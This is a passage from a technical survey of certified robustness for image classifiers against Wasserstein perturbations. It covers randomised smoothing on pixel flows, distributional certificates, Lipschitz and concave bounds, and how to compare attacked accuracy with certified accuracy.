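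No later paper appears to have run a verifier on flows, although newer verifiers could accept them. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (2025) propagates bounds over an ℓ₁ ball stretched by different amounts in different directions. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) track how each layer's inputs depend on the previous layer's outputs, instead of replacing those inputs with an axis-aligned box or ellipsoid. In flow coordinates, the verifier could then rule out h₁ and h₂ both reaching 0.3. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the method certified between 17 and 57.5 percentage points more images than earlier verifiers. Those experiments used ℓ₂ balls, but the method extends to every ℓₚ ball with p ≥ 1, including the ℓ₁ ball of the basic flow certificate.

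## Certifying by random noise on the flows

All the certificates so far bound the hidden units, and those bounds loosen as the network gets deeper. Randomised smoothing avoids these bounds by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier makes many noisy copies of an image, runs an ordinary network (the base classifier) on each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. Two nearby images produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so their votes can't differ much, whatever the network computes. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee of this kind for Gaussian noise and ℓ₂ perturbations. Levine and Feizi extended the approach to Wasserstein balls by adding the noise to the flows between neighbouring pixels.

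### How fast the vote can change

Levine and Feizi use Laplace noise, whose density at t is proportional to exp(−|t|/b). Its standard deviation, the noise level σ, is √2·b. If an attacker shifts one coordinate of the input by vᵢ, the density at any point changes by a factor of at most exp(|vᵢ|/b), because |t − vᵢ| and |t| differ by at most |vᵢ|. Multiplying over all coordinates gives a factor of at most exp(‖v‖₁/b), and the probability that the base classifier returns a particular class changes by at most the same factor.

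Let p be a lower bound on the leading class's share of the vote. After a shift of ℓ₁ norm r, that share is still at least p·exp(−r/b), and all the other classes together have at most (1 − p)·exp(r/b). The leading class therefore still wins as long as

r ≤ (b/2) ln(p/(1 − p)).

Levine and Feizi took this bound from Lecuyer and colleagues, who derived it from differential privacy, a theory of how much a randomised output can reveal about its input.

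To apply it to flows, the smoothed classifier draws Laplace noise η for every flow and classifies x + Aη, where A is the matrix that turns flows into pixel changes. If the cheapest flow from x to an altered image z is v, then z + Aη = x + A(v + η). The attack has only moved the centre of the noise by v, and by the flow lemma ‖v‖₁ is the city-block Wasserstein distance. The classifier never needs to know v. Dividing by √2 for Euclidean cost and substituting b = σ/√2 gives

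certified radius = (σ/4) ln(p/(1 − p)).

Each image here has a total intensity of 1, so the budget and the radius are equal. With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.999, the radius is 0.0025 × 6.91, or about 0.017.

This noise is large relative to the pixel values. If a digit's total intensity was 100 before rescaling, a white pixel holds 0.01 afterward, which equals the standard deviation of the noise on a single flow. Most pixels touch four flows, so their noise has twice that standard deviation. An ordinary network would fail on such images, and Levine and Feizi train the base classifier on images with the same kind of noise.

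### The number of samples limits the radius

No one can compute the vote shares exactly, so Levine and Feizi estimate them with a procedure from Cohen and colleagues. They classify 1,000 noisy copies to pick the leading class, then 10,000 fresh copies to find a lower bound p on its vote share that holds with 95% confidence. Each certificate therefore takes 11,000 runs of the network, but the method works for any architecture and depth.

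Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the true share could be slightly below 1. The 95% lower bound is then 0.05^(1/10,000), or about 0.9997, which gives a radius of about 0.020 at σ = 0.01, the largest any image can get with that noise level and number of copies. Using ten times as many copies would raise this limit only to 0.026, because the radius grows with the logarithm of the sample size. For the same reason, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% lowers the limit with 10,000 copies only from 0.020 to 0.018.

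This limit affects the published results. At σ = 0.005, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 0.0101, and if one copy is classified differently, the radius drops to 0.0096. Levine and Feizi report a median certified radius of 0.0101 for MNIST at this noise level. The median image must therefore have had a unanimous vote, so the number of samples determined its radius.

### Noise on flows and noise on pixels

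Levine and Feizi compared their method with adding Laplace noise to each pixel separately, which also gives a Wasserstein certificate, at half the ℓ₁ radius. In their MNIST results below, "one copy" is the base classifier's accuracy on a single noisy image, and "vote" is the smoothed classifier's accuracy.

| σ | Flows: one copy | Flows: vote | Flows: median radius | Pixels: one copy | Pixels: vote | Pixels: median radius |
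|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 97.9% | 98.7% | 0.0101 | 97.5% | 98.9% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 95.0% | 98.0% | 0.0132 | 89.3% | 97.4% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 79.7% | 94.0% | 0.0095 | 67.1% | 91.1% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 43.7% | 74.2% | 0 | 33.8% | 61.4% | 0 |

Increasing σ raises the factor that multiplies the logarithm, but it also lowers p. The best compromise for flows is σ = 0.01, where the median radius of 0.0132 corresponds to a p of about 0.995. At σ = 0.05 the smoothed classifier still classifies 74% of images correctly, but its median certified radius is zero. The leading class probably gets less than half the votes on many of these images, in which case the formula gives no positive radius.

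For equal vote shares, the flow formula gives a radius only √2 times that of the pixel formula. At σ = 0.01, the measured radius is 2.5 times as large, because the base classifier is more robust to noise on the flows. Levine and Feizi explain this by considering a square patch of k × k pixels. The patch's total intensity is likely to be a useful feature, since it shows whether part of a digit's stroke passes through. Independent pixel noise adds a variance of k²σ² to that total, in proportion to the patch's area. Flow noise inside the patch only moves intensity between its pixels, which leaves the total unchanged. Only the flows across the patch's edge add variance, and they add 4kσ², in proportion to its perimeter.

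For a 14 × 14 patch in the interior of the image, the variance is 56σ² with flow noise and 196σ² with pixel noise. For a single pixel, it is 4σ² with flow noise and σ² with pixel noise, and the two are equal for a 4 × 4 patch. So flow noise should help when a classifier relies on regions wider than four pixels and hurt when it relies on finer detail. Levine and Feizi offer this argument as a plausible intuition and did not test it separately.

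The CIFAR-10 experiments add noise to the flows of each colour channel independently. The largest median radius is 0.000223, at σ = 0.0002, where the smoothed classifier labels 77.6% of images correctly. At σ = 0.00005, its accuracy is 87.0% and the median radius is 0.000101, which is again the largest radius that a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies can certify.

### The smoothed classifier under attack

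A majority vote changes in jumps, so it gives an attacker no useful gradient. Levine and Feizi therefore attacked the base classifier's class probabilities, averaged over 128 noisy copies at each step. They used projected Sinkhorn with its original settings, and after every step they took a full vote over 10,000 noisy copies to check whether the decision had changed. If the vote was too close to call and the classifier abstained, they counted the attack as a success. Because the vote is random, checking it repeatedly also gives the attack extra chances to succeed by luck.

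On MNIST, the median radius the smoothed classifier withstood was still two orders of magnitude larger than the median certified radius. Levine and Feizi conclude that both better certificates and better attacks are needed. The weakness of projected Sinkhorn accounts for part of the gap.

As a practical defence, smoothing did better than no defence on both datasets. On MNIST, it also did better than the network that Wong and colleagues had trained against attacks when perturbations were small, but worse when they were large. On CIFAR-10, smoothing was less robust than the attack-trained network.

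### A better bound from the same votes

The bound of Lecuyer and colleagues assumes that the leading class loses as much as possible while the others gain as much as possible. But the shares always sum to 1. If the other classes together hold less than half the vote, the leading class has more than half and wins. It is therefore enough that (1 − p)·exp(r/b) stays below ½, which for Euclidean cost gives

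certified radius = (σ/2) ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) list the ℓ₁ form of this radius in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* and credit it to Teng, Lee and Yuan. They show that it is the best possible for Laplace noise when only p is known about the base classifier. At σ = 0.01 and p = 0.999, using it raises the certified radius from 0.017 to 0.031.

Both formulas increase with p, so the published medians can be converted directly. With the same networks and votes, the best median rises from 0.0132 to about 0.023 on MNIST and from 0.000223 to about 0.00038 on CIFAR-10. Wegel and colleagues' flow certificates on a small network were about four times as large as those from smoothing. With the better bound for smoothing, they are only a little over twice as large, or about 1.6 times as large if their radii were in city-block units.

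Even the best bound in terms of p has to hold for the worst base classifier with that vote share, so for other classifiers the certified radius can be well below the distance to the nearest adversarial image. Suppose a linear classifier gets the running image wrong once the score with weights (0, 1, 3, 0) reaches 2.15. The nearest adversarial image is then at a distance of 0.225. This is also the distance for the smoothed classifier, because Laplace noise is symmetric and so smoothing doesn't change a linear classifier's decisions. With noise of scale b = 0.05 on each of the three flows, the base classifier is right on 97.6% of noisy copies. The older bound then certifies a radius of 0.093 and the better one 0.152.

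With exact vote shares and very little noise, the better bound would approach 0.183, the radius of the basic flow certificate. The older bound stays at about 0.1 or below at any noise level.

### High dimension

Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on every smoothing method whose certificate depends only on vote shares. The noise must be wide enough to make nearby images look alike, but narrow enough that images a fixed distance apart remain distinguishable. Under these conditions, the certified ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ radius is at most a constant multiple of that fixed distance, however many pixels the image has. For ℓ∞, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. The theorem behind these results covers any norm. The Wasserstein distance between images of equal total intensity is a norm of their difference, so adding noise to flows instead of pixels does not avoid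 the limit.

In practice, Yang and colleagues found that the ℓ₁ radii they could certify were of the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, whose images are far larger. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) reports a similar pattern for ℓ₂ radii and tries to get around the barrier. One option is to measure more about the base classifier than its vote share, but Yang and colleagues note that an existing algorithm that does this is 100 times slower.

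If the certified budget stays roughly constant, the radius must fall as images grow and their total intensity rises. This explains much of the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10. The best median radius from flow noise is 59 times smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but the budget is only about 4 times smaller (0.32 compared with 1.3). A 224 × 224 colour photograph with the average brightness of CIFAR-10 has a total intensity of about 71,000, so a budget of 0.32 would correspond to a radius of about 0.0000045. This is roughly a thousandth of the radius of 0.005 at which Wu and colleagues attacked ImageNet.

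### Better noise for ℓ₁ perturbations

Other kinds of noise have since produced much larger ℓ₁ certificates on ordinary pixels. Yang and colleagues found that uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value from −λ to λ, gives larger certificates than Laplace noise. It certifies an ℓ₁ radius of 2λ(p − ½).

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, then replaced additive noise with random cuts. Their method cuts each pixel's range from 0 to 1 at random and replaces the pixel's value with the midpoint of the piece containing it. Two images give the same noisy copy unless a cut falls between their values at some pixel, which happens with probability at most ‖v‖₁/(2λ), where 2λ is now the spacing of the cuts. This bound holds even if the cuts at different pixels are dependent, so a single random number can set all of them. Stored images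 have only 256 brightness levels, so the method can try every possible value of that number and count the votes exactly. The certificate then holds with certainty, and at the highest noise level tested, computing it took 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 13.44 seconds for 100,000 samples of uniform noise.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ₁ radii for networks trained on noisy images without other techniques. Each entry uses the best noise level for that radius.

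| Noise on pixels | ℓ₁ radius 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 3% |
| Uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 18% |
| Random cuts | 72% | 63% | 51% | 34% |

These pixel certificates appear to beat the published flow certificates on Wasserstein balls. An ℓ₁ radius of 2 covers a Wasserstein budget of 1, which for an average CIFAR-10 image is a radius of about 0.00069. Random cuts certify just over half the images at that radius, so their median certified radius is about three times the 0.000223 from flow noise. Part of the advantage comes from using more noise, which lowers the network's accuracy without an attack to 68%. But a network with 77.9% accuracy, about the same as the flow-smoothed one, still certifies 63% of images at an ℓ₁ radius of 1, or a Wasserstein radius of about 0.00034. The comparison is approximate because total intensity varies between images and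 the networks and training differ.

Nobody appears to have applied uniform noise or random cuts to flows. Uniform noise would be easy to use, since it is additive and the argument for Laplace noise also applies to it. But it might not help on MNIST. Even a unanimous vote certifies a Euclidean radius of only 1.22σ, so uniform noise works best at high noise levels, where accuracy on MNIST falls quickly. If the vote shares were the same as under Laplace noise, the best median at the noise levels in the MNIST table would be about 0.018, below the 0.023 from the better Laplace bound.

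Random cuts are harder to transfer because they need the flows as input. Many different flows can produce the same altered two-dimensional image, so the classifier can't recover the one the attacker used. A fixed rule for choosing a flow could assign distant flows to nearby images, and the guarantee would then fail. Additive noise avoids this problem because the noisy image depends only on the image received. In a single row of pixels the flow is unique, so random cuts should work there.

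The only later experiment with flow noise appears to be on one-dimensional signals. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* applies the 2019 Laplace bound to heartbeat recordings, averaging the network's output over 100 noisy copies of each. With σ = 0.01, it reports a certified accuracy of 100% at radii below 0.01, declining as the radius increases to 0.1. The paper describes no confidence bound for the average. At 95% confidence, 100 copies can certify a radius of only about 0.012, even if the network classifies them all the same way, so the results at larger radii are estimates rather than certificates. The paper concludes that smoothing had "limited success" and calls for certificates designed for time series.

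## Certifying against shifts of the whole data distribution

The certificates so far each apply to a single image. A distributional certificate instead gives an upper bound on the expected loss over every distribution in the distributional ball. For example, it might prove that no shift within the ball raises the average loss above 0.3.

Let c(z, x) be the cost of moving one unit of probability from a data point x to an altered point z. The cost is usually a norm of the difference between the two images, or its square. Changing the label has infinite cost, so the attacker can alter only the image. The budget ρ is the largest total transport cost allowed.

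### The dual with images in place of pixels

Let ℓ(z) be the classifier's loss at z, and give each of N data points x₁, …, x_N the probability 1/N. Strong duality then says:

largest expected loss in the ball = min over λ ≥ 0 of λρ + (1/N) Σᵢ max over z of (ℓ(z) − λc(z, xᵢ))

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, give this result for continuous losses and costs. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, state it for a wider class of costs, including infinite ones. The formula has the same form as D(λ), the dual for a single image:

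| | Ball around one image | Distributional ball |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | intensity | probability |
| Amount at each starting place | xᵢ at pixel i | 1/N at data point i |
| Value of a destination | the weight cⱼ | the loss ℓ(z) |
| Possible destinations | the pixels of the image | every possible image |

The distributional problem is much harder because of the difference in the last row. For one image, the verifier picks the best destination from a finite list, but here it has to maximise a neural network's loss, minus a penalty, over all images. If gradient ascent stops at a local maximum, the result may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so it can't serve as a certificate. If the inner maximum is exact or overestimated, a poor choice of λ only loosens the bound.

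The usual attack, which alters each image separately, also fits this formula. Birrell and Shen write it as a transport cost that is zero up to a distance δ and infinite beyond it. The multiplier λ then has no effect, and the inner problem becomes the search for the worst image within distance δ. They also study softer versions that let an altered image leave the δ-ball, with a transport cost that grows with the distance.

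### What an average budget allows

Suppose the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Let dᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong, or zero if it already gets xᵢ wrong. Moving there produces a loss of 1 and costs λdᵢ, so the dual becomes:

largest error rate = min over λ ≥ 0 of λρ + (1/N) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − λdᵢ)

Suppose four equally likely images are at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 from an error. An attacker who may move each image by up to 0.15 can move only the first to an error. If 0.15 instead limits the average distance, moving the first image to an error adds 0.025 to the average and moving the second adds 0.05. The remaining 0.075 is enough to move three quarters of the third image's probability. The error rate is then 68.75%, and the dual at λ = 2.5 gives the same figure.

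| What is limited to 0.15 | Largest error rate |
|---|---|
| distance moved by every image | 25% |
| root mean square of the distances | 56.25% |
| mean of the distances | 68.75% |

These three limits correspond to p = ∞, p = 2 and p = 1. Each allows every shift that the one before it allows, so a certificate for a limit on the mean also holds against an attacker with a cap on every image. But accuracy under a standard attack, which caps every image, may greatly overstate accuracy when only the mean is limited.

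The formula also turns certificates for single images into a distributional one. A certified radius is never larger than dᵢ, so using it in place of dᵢ gives a valid upper bound on the error rate. For example, Levine and Feizi's best median radius on MNIST was 0.0132, measured in Wasserstein distance between images. Setting λ = 1/0.0132 and counting the half of the images with smaller radii as errors gives a bound of ½ + ρ/0.0132. At an average budget of 0.001, at most 57.6% of the probability can end up misclassified. The full list of radii would give a lower figure. (Each of those certificates also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, which a careful bound would have to include.)

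### A smooth loss and a high price

Sinha and colleagues make the inner problem solvable by restricting the loss and the penalty weight λ. Suppose the slope of the loss changes by at most κ per unit of distance, and the transport cost is half the squared Euclidean distance. The loss can then curve upwards by at most κ, and subtracting the penalty adds a downward curvature of λ. If λ is greater than κ, the result is concave with a single peak, which gradient ascent will find. With the full squared distance, which they use in their experiments, λ only has to exceed κ/2.

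ReLU networks don't meet the smoothness requirement, because their slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Sinha and colleagues prove that the inner problem is NP-hard for these networks and recommend smoother units such as the exponential linear unit (ELU).

Their training procedure fixes λ and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training example x.
2. Use gradient ascent to find the image z that maximises ℓ(z) − λc(z, x). The experiments use 15 steps.
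3. Update the network's weights to reduce the loss at z.

This takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training. The budget is the average transport cost of the moves in step 2, measured after training rather than chosen by the user. At that budget the dual bound on the training data is exact, since it equals the average loss on the altered images. The same λ gives a valid but usually looser bound at other budgets.

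That bound applies to the training images. To cover the distribution those images came from, Sinha and colleagues add an error term that depends on the complexity of the family of networks. They concede that this term may be too large for security-critical use, and leave it out of their plots. They also apply the dual directly to a test set, which needs no error term but covers only shifts of those images.

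A test set can also support a claim about the underlying distribution if the network and λ are fixed before the test set is drawn. The inner maxima are then independent samples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 10,000 test images, adding 0.012 to the test bound is enough for 95% confidence.

Making the ball large enough to contain the true distribution is far less practical. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* cites a bound on the expected distance between the sample and the true distribution. The bound shrinks like N^(−1/n), where N is the number of training images and n is the number of pixel values in each. For CIFAR-10, with N = 50,000 and n = 3,072, this factor is still 0.996.

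#### Experiments and where the guarantee stops

In the first experiment, Sinha and colleagues generated points in the plane and labelled them by their distance from the origin, with an empty band between the two classes. They trained networks with two small hidden layers. The ELU network learned a symmetric boundary that was shifted outwards, away from the inner class, which held 70% of the points. The ReLU network trained in the same way had a lopsided boundary. The ELU network's certificate was almost tight near the budget reached in training.

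On MNIST, the ELU network that Sinha and colleagues trained by their own method reached at least 99% accuracy, as did the networks they trained by other methods, but it withstood projected gradient attacks better. The inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. For the remaining 2%, gradient ascent may have missed the worst image, so the plotted certificate isn't strictly a proof. They suggest checking concavity through second derivatives at each training image, but they call this check approximate, and it doesn't rule out stronger curvature elsewhere.

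Halving the penalty on perturbations to train for a larger budget caused concavity to fail for more than 10% of the images. The paper describes its method as just another heuristic in that case. Against large attacks, networks trained with this method did worse than networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks.

The third experiment used the same kind of perturbation to train a controller that balances a pole on a cart for up to 400 steps. With a heavier pole, the average run lasted 150 steps after ordinary training and 334 after training with perturbations. The average rose from 245 to 400 with a shorter pole, and from 190 to 399 with stronger gravity. In the original environment, it stayed at about 400. The experiment measured these improvements but did not certify them.

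### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant L is a limit on how much the loss can change per unit of distance. Setting λ = L in the dual gives the largest-slope bound again, with images in place of pixels:

largest expected loss ≤ average loss on the data + Lρ.

This bound avoids the inner search entirely, and it works for ReLU networks.

The bound can be loose even when L is exact. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a single number x as input. The loss is |x| for x between −1 and 1, and ½|x| + ½ elsewhere. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 because of the steep part around zero. If the only data point is x = 2, the attacker does best by moving it to the right, where the loss rises by ½ per unit. At λ = ½, no destination is better for the attacker than staying at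 2, so the worst-case loss is exactly 1.5 + ½ρ, while the Lipschitz bound is 1.5 + ρ.

In a deep network, L is hard to compute. Multiplying the layers' largest stretch factors is fast, but it assumes that one input can hit the worst case in every layer at once. Le and colleagues use the steepest linear piece of the whole ReLU network, which gives a smaller constant, but the network can have exponentially many pieces. They also prove that the resulting bound is exact if the steepest piece extends forever in its steepest direction, because the attacker can then move a tiny amount of probability very far. This proof doesn't apply to valid images, because their pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which rules out such moves.

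For Transformers, the explicit bound on L grows as the input size raised to half the number of blocks. With 12 blocks, doubling the input size multiplies the bound by 64.

Adding random noise to the input gives a Lipschitz constant without any analysis of the network's layers. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) applies this smoothing to distribution shifts. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the share of an input's noisy copies that any network misclassifies changes by at most about 0.4/σ per unit of Euclidean distance the input moves. At σ = 0.25, moving inputs by at most 0.1 on average can therefore raise the expected share by at most 0.16.

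### Replacing the straight line by a curve

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives a bound that can flatten as the budget ρ grows. For each distance t, the method finds the largest rise in loss that moving any single data point by at most t can cause. It then takes the lowest concave curve that never falls below these values. The height of this curve at ρ is an upper bound on the rise in expected loss, because the average height of a concave curve over several distances is never greater than its height at the average distance.

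Chu also gives a lower bound, computed for each data point separately and then averaged. The table shows both bounds for the one-dimensional loss above, now with two equally likely data points, at 0 and 2. All figures are increases in the expected loss, calculated by hand.

| Average budget | Chu's lower bound | True rise | Concave certificate | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
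| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |

At a budget of 1, the concave certificate is too high because it treats both points as if they were at 0, where the loss is steepest. At a budget of 2, it is still too high, but it is now lower than the Lipschitz bound.

Finding the exact curve for a network is usually intractable, so Chu bounds the curve for each layer and combines the results. This improves on the Lipschitz bound for layers whose output levels off. If each input to a layer of sigmoid units changes by at most 10, no output can change by more than 0.99, whereas the Lipschitz bound allows 2.5. For linear layers, ReLUs and the cross-entropy loss (the usual training loss for classifiers), the curve is the Lipschitz line, so the method doesn't improve the bound for a plain ReLU classifier.

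The experiments are small. Chu trained a network with two layers of 16 units to predict travel times in Madrid, and at budgets up to 0.001 the new certificate was tighter than the Lipschitz one. A second experiment, on MNIST, measured the difference between training and test accuracy. Neither experiment gives a certified error rate for images.

### Low worst-case loss with a high error rate

Le and colleagues have since rewritten their paper and renamed it *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*. The new version no longer lists the Lipschitz certificates among its contributions. Its main theoretical result is that a classifier with a low worst-case loss can have a high worst-case error rate, even if the worst-case loss is computed exactly.

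They prove that a loss ranks classifiers in the same order as the error rate, for every dataset and budget, only if it is a fixed positive amount for each error plus a constant that depends on the label. Cross-entropy doesn't have this form. A classifier whose worst-case error rate is close to 100% can have a lower worst-case cross-entropy than one that never errs.

In a simple example, there are ten classes and all the data comes from one of them. Classifiers A and B each give fixed scores, whatever the image. A puts the true class barely ahead of nine almost equal rivals, so it is always right, with a cross-entropy of about ln 10, or 2.30. B is always wrong because it puts one rival barely ahead of the true class, but the other eight are far behind, so its cross-entropy is only about ln 2, or 0.69. Altering the images doesn't change either classifier's scores, so these are also the worst-case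 values for every budget.

A bound on cross-entropy can still certify accuracy. Every misclassified example has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, so dividing the bound by 0.69 gives an upper limit on the error rate. A worst-case loss of 0.1 means at most 14.4% of the probability mass is misclassified. No attack can fool classifier A, but the same division gives it a limit above 100%, so its certificate is valid but useless.

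The two rankings can also disagree for real networks. Le and colleagues compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others, using attacks to estimate both quantities. One of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the reference network under all three kinds of budget.

### Attacks that share one budget

The attack in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* starts from an approximation for small budgets. When the root mean square distance is limited to ε, the expected loss rises by about ε times the root mean square length of the loss gradients. The attacker achieves this by moving each image in proportion to its gradient. For example, if two images have gradients of length 1 and 7 and ε is 0.1, the attacker moves them by 0.02 and 0.14. This raises the average loss by about 0.5, compared with about 0.4 if both images moved by 0.1.

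The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist attacks. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, caps the change to each image. The attacks in the other two columns limit the root mean square of the changes across all images.

| Norm and size | AutoAttack | Shared budget, standard loss | Shared budget, adjusted loss |
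|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.66% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| ℓ₂, 0.5 | 75.78% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

With the standard loss (a ratio of score differences), the attack did worse than AutoAttack despite searching a larger set, probably because it wasted budget on images that were already misclassified. The adjusted loss is zero on those images, so the attack leaves them unchanged.

The same approximation gives a fast estimate of a lower limit on robust accuracy. For one common architecture, the estimate took 0.55 seconds per 100 images, compared with 401 seconds for AutoAttack. But the estimate is not a certificate, because it is guaranteed only as the budget shrinks to zero. At 8/255, it was higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack for some networks, which is impossible for a true lower limit. The paper also derives two training methods but does not test them. Members of the same group returned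 to training in *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks*.

Le and colleagues attack the error rate itself. They first search for the nearest error around each image by following the gradient towards a few rival classes and then bisecting back to the boundary. They then solve a linear program to find how much of each image's probability to move. This is the same calculation as in the four-image example, but it uses the distances found by the search instead of the true ones. They credit Ho-Nguyen and Wright, and Yang and Gao, with the idea of measuring robustness by the distance to an error.

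On one CIFAR-10 network with a root mean square limit of 8/255, the older distributional attack left 46.71% of the probability correctly classified. Adding candidates from a larger attack and the halving step, then solving the linear program, lowered this to 31.42%. With candidates from their own search, it fell to 25.19%. The next table gives the lowest accuracy any of their attacks reached on one network per dataset, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

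| Dataset | No attack | Cap on every image | Root mean square limited | Mean limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

An accuracy of zero in the last column means that the average distance to the nearest error is at most the budget. Therefore, no distributional certificate at that average budget can prove an error rate below 100% for those two networks.

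## Measuring the gap between attack and certificate

Levine and Feizi measured an attacked radius for their smoothed MNIST classifier that was about a hundred times the certified one. A gap that large could come from a weak attack, a loose proof, or a comparison of the two under different conditions. Finding out which requires running the attack and computing the certificate under the same conditions.

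### A like-for-like comparison

1. Fix one classifier. For a smoothed classifier, this includes the noise level, the number of votes and the rule for abstaining, and the attack has to change the vote, since fooling the base network isn't enough.
2. Use the same test images for both, and give any image that the classifier gets wrong without an attack a radius of zero.
3. Write down one perturbation set, including the pixel range, ground cost and treatment of colour. Every adversarial image must lie in this set, and the certificate must cover all of it.
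4. Compute each adversarial image's exact distance from the original with a linear programming solver. The attack's nominal radius can be much larger.
5. Choose several radii, starting within the range that the certificates reach. At each one, report the attacked accuracy, the certified accuracy and the difference between them, which is the share of images left undecided.

An image should count as broken at radius r if any run of any attack has found an adversarial image within distance r. Accuracy under attack then can't rise with the radius. It did rise for repaired Frank-Wolfe on the MNIST network trained against projected Sinkhorn, and the rule would lower accuracy under that attack at radius 0.5 from 39.6% to at most 4.8%. The rule also combines different attacks. Wu and colleagues report that their own trained MNIST network keeps 59.7% accuracy against all three attacks at radius 0.5,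 but that is the accuracy under the strongest single attack. If the other two broke any images that the strongest one missed, the combined accuracy is lower.

Recording results for each image also exposes mistakes. If an attack succeeds on an image within its certified radius, then the attack, the certificate or the unit conversion is wrong, although a few such cases can occur by chance when certificates hold with 95% confidence. With only 100 test images, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

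Certificates usually reach only small radii, where attacks need different settings. Hu and colleagues found that cutting the step size to half the radius helps when the radius is below about 0.06. Projected Sinkhorn is a particularly poor choice at such radii. Wu and colleagues explain that when the image to be projected is already close to the original, the squared distance in the objective is tiny and the entropy term dominates.

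### Four causes and a test for each

For a single image, the ratio of attacked to certified radius is the ratio of attacked to true radius multiplied by the ratio of true to certified radius. In the two-unit network from earlier, the dual certificate holds up to a budget of 0.183, and the first adversarial image appears at 0.25. If an attack first succeeded at 0.4, the total ratio would be 2.2, with a factor of 1.6 due to the attack and about 1.4 due to the certificate.

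| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Weak attack | attack the same network with an exact solver |
| Loose relaxation | run a complete verifier on a small network |
| Mismatched sets | recompute both results on one set |
| Too few samples (smoothing only) | raise the number of noisy copies |

A weak attack can widen the gap, and the choice of solver can determine almost the whole result. On the MNIST network trained against projected Sinkhorn, that attack left 86.5% of images correctly classified at radius 0.5, while exact projection left 0.6%. A quick first check is to measure how much of the perturbation budget the attack uses. At radius 0.5 on an ordinary network, projected Sinkhorn's images were on average 0.11 from the originals, compared with 0.49 for exact projection, or 0.44 after the repair step. Even with exact projection, the search can miss the nearest adversarial image.

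**Loose relaxation.** A complete verifier finds the true radius, which shows how much of the gap comes from the attack and how much from the certificate. One option is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, a 0/1 variable for each undecided ReLU indicates whether it is on. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes this method as sound and complete if the network and the input set are piecewise linear. The Wasserstein ball in flow coordinates is such an input set.

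The solver can minimise the total flow while requiring the margin over a rival class to be zero or less. Repeating this for every rival gives the nearest adversarial image and its exact city-block distance. A network with five layers of 20 units needs at most 100 0/1 variables. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that complete verification takes more computation than approximate bounds. The test is therefore realistic only on small networks, and the looseness it finds may not carry over to large ones. It also doesn't work for a smoothed classifier, because the vote share is an average over random noise and not a piecewise linear function of the image.

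The smoothing certificate covers images with pixels above 1, which a valid attack may not use. An attack used to judge the proof alone should also ignore this limit, but one used to judge the classifier has to respect it. On an ordinary MNIST network at radius 0.1, enforcing the limit raised accuracy under exact projection by about 21 percentage points, which would widen the undecided share by the same amount.

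Part of the gap may come from using too few samples. At σ = 0.01, the noise level with the best median certificate, the median image's radius of 0.0132 corresponds to about 39 dissenting votes out of 10,000. If the true vote share equals the observed one, unlimited samples would raise that radius only to about 0.0139. Sample size matters more at σ = 0.005, where the median image's vote was unanimous. Ten times as many samples could raise its radius from 0.0101 to 0.0130.

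### The hundredfold gap for smoothing

Levine and Feizi's study appears to be the only one to report both an attacked and a certified radius for one model on this perturbation set. Wegel and colleagues propose both an attack and a certificate but don't compare the two on the same network. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) plots certified and measured accuracy together, but it does so for different models and for shifts of the data distribution. The certified accuracy of its smoothed model is often higher than the measured accuracy of an undefended one. This is a good result for the defence, but it doesn't measure the gap, because one model's certified accuracy can't exceed its own accuracy on the same data.

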